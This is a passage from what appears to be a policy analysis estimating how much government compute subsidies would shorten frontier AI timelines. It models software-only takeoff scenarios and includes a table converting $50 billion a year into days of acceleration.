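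For a one-off subsidy, the cause of the faster progress hardly matters. The same extra chips add about as much capability as before, but the frontier now gains that much in half the time, so ten percent more compute saves about 11 days instead of 22. The gain is larger if AI does much of the research, because the extra chips then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. In the version of the Whitfill model that includes labor, letting labor rise with compute raises the gain to about 16 days.

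The cause matters more for growth. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage would slow even labs whose AI does most of the work, and a policy that relieved the shortage would bring the dates forward by months. If METR's 80 percent figure is right and AI researchers can find better methods without many more experiments, progress would continue through a chip shortage and subsidies would matter less.

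In a full software-only takeoff, extra chips would save time in proportion to the length of the takeoff. With Gan's elasticity and almost no growth in compute, 10 percent more research compute would shorten a takeoff by about 5 percent, which is 17 days for a one-year takeoff and 4 days for a three-month one. Cotra points out that simply extrapolating the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. On that schedule, nearly all the factories and data centers that governments are now subsidizing would open too late to matter.

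### From public money to days

The table estimates how much $50 billion a year of public money would shorten frontier AI timelines. This sum is 5 percent of the world's yearly spending on data centers and far more than any allied program spends now. The estimates assume that subsidies continue and grow with the market, because a one-year subsidy would raise compute only temporarily.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Where the number comes from |
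|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money per year | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn | Assumed, for scale |
| Share that lowers the cost of compute everywhere, instead of paying for bids over where to build | 25% | 50% | 100% | Assumed, because most of the projects examined had moved |
| Supply elasticity, with a demand elasticity of 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | Illustrative |
| Extra compute worldwide | 0.2% | 1.1% | 4.3% | Calculated |
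| Frontier labs' share of the new compute | 25% | 50% | 75% | Assumed |
| Extra compute at the labs, if they hold half of existing compute | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.4% | Calculated, with the half based on Epoch AI |
| Time gained per 10% more compute, if compute doubles every six months | 11 days | 16 days | 25 days | Whitfill model, with and without the acceleration METR found |
| **Time gained** | **3 hours** | **2 days** | **16 days** | Calculated |

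The high case requires three things all at once: factories and power companies expand quickly, governments spend nothing on outbidding one another, and frontier labs get three-quarters of the new chips. Chips and memory were so scarce in 2026 that supply was probably much closer to the low case, though the same subsidy could have an effect closer to the middle case by 2030 as new factories open.

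Subsidies could also delay frontier AI if they moved projects to places where connecting to the grid takes longer. If this left the labs with 1 percent less compute, the delay would be about as long as the speedup in the middle case.

The table leaves out the two ways in which public money could make a difference of months: preventing a slowdown in compute growth, and limiting the damage if Taiwan's chip supply failed. Estimating either effect requires predicting what would limit compute several years from now without the subsidy, so the result would be mostly a guess. A government that wanted to bring AI forward would do better to look for the part of the supply chain that will limit growth in 2029 or 2030 than to bid more for data centers today.

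Even the gain in the high case is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project made its two medians for full coding automation about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. That shift is more than 30 times the gain in the high case.
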